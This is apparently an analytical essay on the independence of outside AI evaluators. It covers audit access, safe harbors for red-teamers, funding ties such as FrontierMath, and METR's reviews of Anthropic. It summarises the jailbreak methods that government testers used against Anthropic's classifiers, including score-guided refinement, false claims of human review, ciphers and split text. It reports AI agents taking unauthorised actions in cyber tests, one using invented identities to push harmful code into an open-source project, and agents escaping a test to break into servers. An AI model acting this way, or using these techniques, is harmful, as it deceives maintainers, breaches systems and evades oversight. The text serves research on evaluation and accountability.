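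A weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade regulators or the public to trust a model without good reason. Developers also have little incentive to offer more access, since deeper scrutiny could expose flaws and create legal liability, and black-box testing could become the accepted standard. Whether a limited test misleads people depends largely on how the developer presents it. OpenAI's o1 system card listed what METR and Apollo had lacked, which let readers discount the results. Casper and colleagues ask for that kind of disclosure in every audit, and it is their easiest recommendation to accept because it takes little effort and reveals no trade secrets.

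### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Most researchers who study AI models have no agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies' terms of service discouraged these researchers from looking for serious flaws. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of this work, such as jailbreaking.

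"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming", a 2024 paper, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing images, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. The evidence comes partly from informal conversations among researchers, so it cannot show how many others avoided such work. The paper also notes that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

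They proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers acting in good faith, including under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

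One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise would cover only people who could later show that they had followed the rules, and that the company would not be the sole judge of that. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company must decide whether to block suspicious activity while it is happening. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that companies offer an independent appeal. Advance approval would help a company tell researchers from criminals, but the approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse, which might make it cautious about whom it accepts. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

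OpenAI responded to an early draft of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. According to the paper, Cohere, a developer of language models, permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for traditional security research but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

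More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. The letter's organisers later wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that leading companies' terms still prohibited outside safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing (HackerOne 2026). It also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The framework is voluntary, so researchers still depend on each company to adopt it.

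### Deeper access in 2025 and a refusal in 2026

By September 2025, Anthropic was giving CAISI and UK AISI much more than prompt access for testing its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get harmful answers from Claude. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access to early versions of the filters, models with and without protection, details of how the safeguards worked, and lists of known weaknesses. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

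Testers could also see the classifiers' scores. A score shows whether a change brought a blocked attack closer to getting through, so an attacker can keep improving it. Without scores, the attacker learns only that the message was blocked. The government testers built an automated system that refined attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works across many harmful requests.

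Testers also found that some attacks got past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. Others hid requests in ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

These results support Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but they do not show how much it helped, because nobody gave a comparable team black-box access to see how many of the same flaws it would find. The account also comes from Anthropic itself. Even this access had limits, as Anthropic did not list the weights or fine-tuning among the things it shared.

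A year later, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The institute could still find problems in a later test, but it could no longer report them before launch.

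Ticong reported no reason from Anthropic. One possible factor is an incident involving the previous model, Mythos 5. UK AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. An agent even tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, making up identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.

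Anthropic acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber tests and tightened containment. The incident suggests that deeper access risks more than leaked weights or trade secrets, because a model without its safeguards may act outside the test. But Ticong does not establish that the incident led to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

American restrictions alone do not explain the refusal either. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations because the model could assist with sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. It had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a US government review, but UK AISI could still test that model.

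## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who publishes

A tester that works outside a developer may still depend on it for financial support, an invitation to test, or permission to publish. Financial support includes free use of models as well as fees and grants. Each developer chose its testers and could choose different ones next time. A developer's control over publication could range from a right to correct errors to a veto.

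Staff movement is a fourth tie between testers and developers. Few people know how to test these models, and they move between developers, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and became head of AI safety at US AISI in April 2024. Such moves bring testers knowledge they could hardly get otherwise. They may also make a tester more lenient toward former colleagues or possible employers, but this is hard to measure because nobody knows what a tester without that history would have written.

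### How testers were funded

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote during a fundraising drive that METR had never accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. But she added that it was "not immune from conflicting incentives". Developers gave METR free use of their models, and it was open to donations from their employees, as long as the donors ranked below the senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half its funding. METR has since tightened this rule and now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, though it still makes significant free use of the companies' models.

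METR could pay for the tokens it gets free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model. Its money now comes mostly from donors. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2024 it announced support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. The British institute also funds METR. METR (2026) sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest is public, so outsiders can't inspect every tie.

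Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Gray Swan, Haize Labs and Virtue AI sell testing and software, so a developer whose models they test can also be their customer. Who pays for a test doesn't change whether a jailbreak works, but a paying customer may decide whether the result is disclosed.

Taxpayers funded the American and British institutes, so no developer could cut their income. Los Alamos paid for its own laboratory pilot. But the institutes needed developers to give them models before release, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Public bodies can also withhold results, as UK AISI did with its biology findings.

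### Anthropic offers to pay

In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024), Anthropic argued that the industry needed effective outside testing of frontier systems. On 1 July, the company offered to fund such testing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) describes grants for any outside organisation with a better way to measure advanced abilities.

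According to The Stack, Anthropic asked for proposals in three areas: tests for its AI Safety Levels, measures of advanced capability and safety, and tools for building evaluations. The levels are Anthropic's own scale for deciding what protections a model needs, based on how dangerous it is. Tests for the levels would cover subjects such as cybersecurity and a model's ability to act autonomously.

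A grant to build a test threatens independence less than a fee for judging a particular model does, because if the builder publishes the test, people whom Anthropic never paid can run it. But the funder still influences which questions get studied. A group that wanted a grant had much more reason to propose a measure that fitted Anthropic's levels than a study of whether Anthropic had drawn those levels in the right places.

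Good tests were scarce. AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024) noted that most existing tests were too simple or had answers available online.

### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI designed its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, to avoid both faults. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A model submits its answer as a Python program and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems.

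Contributors earned roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. They signed non-disclosure agreements and had to keep their problems out of email and shared online editors. Many assumed no AI company would see the problems.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owned 300 FrontierMath problems. It could see the statements and solutions of all but a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

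Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25%. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many contributors learned of the arrangement only in January 2025, after someone complained online about the secrecy.

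Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data. He called the outcome a mistake and said Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch later conceded that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, but not systematically. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset.

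Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI's side said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished.

OpenAI's ownership affected what a score on the benchmark meant, though it did not make the answers any less correct. Even without training on the problems, an owner could run early versions of a model on them as often as it liked and keep the changes that raised the score, which rivals could not do. OpenAI denied using the problems this way, but readers had no evidence beyond its denial.

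A holdout set would help, although 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model's true success rate is p on both the 50 held-out problems and the other 250. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/50 + 1/250) )

With p = 0.25, this is 6.7 percentage points. If seeing the solutions had raised o3's score by ten points, the gap could still be mistaken for chance variation.

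When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced a different version of o3 that ran with more computation, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. But Epoch had kept the right to run its own test, and it published a score much less favorable to OpenAI, its sponsor. Users of the benchmark can now also take the funding into account. Our World in Data, for example, notes beside its FrontierMath figures that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

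### Does dependence bias the results?

The argument that relying on developers for access compromises testers' independence is based on the need for repeat access. Testing one model provides little information about the next, and developers can refuse access to later models. Testers therefore have a reason to soften a bad finding or delay reporting it until after a launch.

Good evidence shows that testers need access and that developers can withhold it. On 24 May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch, criticised them for making little real use of external evaluators. He wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety believed it routinely saw models before release. Other evaluators also seemed to have little special access.

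*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had no formal arrangements with developers, though they had given it some non-public access and computing credits. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude had been an informal pilot under non-disclosure agreements, and it had no right to publish the findings. Someone at Anthropic objected online that no outside group was yet able to do a serious audit. METR replied that its main constraint was developers' willingness to share access and information, more than its own capacity or expertise.

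Access improved within months, and METR examined several models that OpenAI and Anthropic released later in 2024. But developers still decided whether to grant access. Anthropic, for example, later refused to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

No clear case of testers softening their findings in 2024 has come to light, but a non-disclosure agreement could hide one. There is better evidence of delayed disclosure. Epoch did not name OpenAI as its sponsor until OpenAI allowed it, though Epoch was withholding a conflict of interest rather than a test result.

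Defenders of the testers argue that reputation gives evaluators a reason to be strict. A developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes, and a nonprofit known for leniency might lose its donors. But this incentive works only if outsiders can tell when an evaluator has been lenient, and they often can't see enough of the evidence.

Published criticism is better evidence of independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated AI research was low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. METR found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic did not cut METR off, and five months later it announced that METR would get much deeper access. That counts against the idea that developers punish criticism,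 but it is one company's behaviour towards a well-known evaluator with plenty of money from donors. A startup with a few large customers might be more cautious about criticising them.

Testers may also accept developers' money because they have no other source, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Epoch approached several potential funders before it made its agreement with OpenAI, and without a sponsor it might have had to build a smaller benchmark or none. METR's fundraising suggests that donors can now support at least one large evaluator.

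### Two legal remedies

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill targeted models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could cause harm on a large scale.

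| | SB 1047 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Whether the developer complied with the law, including its own safety plan | The model and its risks |
| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer |
| Money | The developer pays the auditor | Evaluators must not depend significantly on the developer |
| Publication | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state attorney general can see the full one | Evaluators control publication of their findings, within confidentiality agreements |
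| Main exceptions | Models below the cost threshold | Models similar to one already judged safe, or no qualified evaluator found |

SB 1047 would have required developers to have an auditor, but they could still have picked a lenient one. An auditor could also have truthfully reported that a developer had followed a weak plan. The Code addresses dependence more directly by limiting financial ties and barring companies from retaliating against outside evaluators who test responsibly. However, its exceptions leave a lot to the company's judgment, and a company can more easily find nobody qualified when there are few evaluators.

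Neither remedy does much about staff movement. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires less than either. Large developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026 METR had far more access to Anthropic than any outside tester described in the 2024 system cards. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

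METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the question and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

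Readers can't fully check that conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms which important evidence was missing.

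These terms were better than METR's earlier ones. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

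But readers lost more from the November redactions than from some earlier ones. Lucas Sato of METR said that the cuts to its 2025 report on GPT-5 had not affected its conclusions. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risks justified on balance. A company has more reason to censor testers' reports when the testers have seen more of its secrets.

METR contradicted Anthropic despite the company's power to redact. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version that METR read, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)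 agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This fits Anthropic's explanation that it was protecting secrets from competitors, because a company trying to avoid embarrassment would have wanted that finding removed, but it does not show that every redaction was necessary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued weeks earlier that the public needs to see the evidence about risk as well as the experts' verdict. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. METR's assessment was independent in its funding but not in its publication, by the definition of independence used here.

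### OpenAI's dismissals

Outside testers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

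The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

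OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called these a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have authorised Korbak to speak to METR but not to share a particular piece of information. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or punished useful candour.

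Either way, the dismissals could affect future evaluations. The letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, an evaluator would learn less even with the same contract and access to models. METR still published work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it announced the results of a three-week test of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which a METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit had found several new vulnerabilities.
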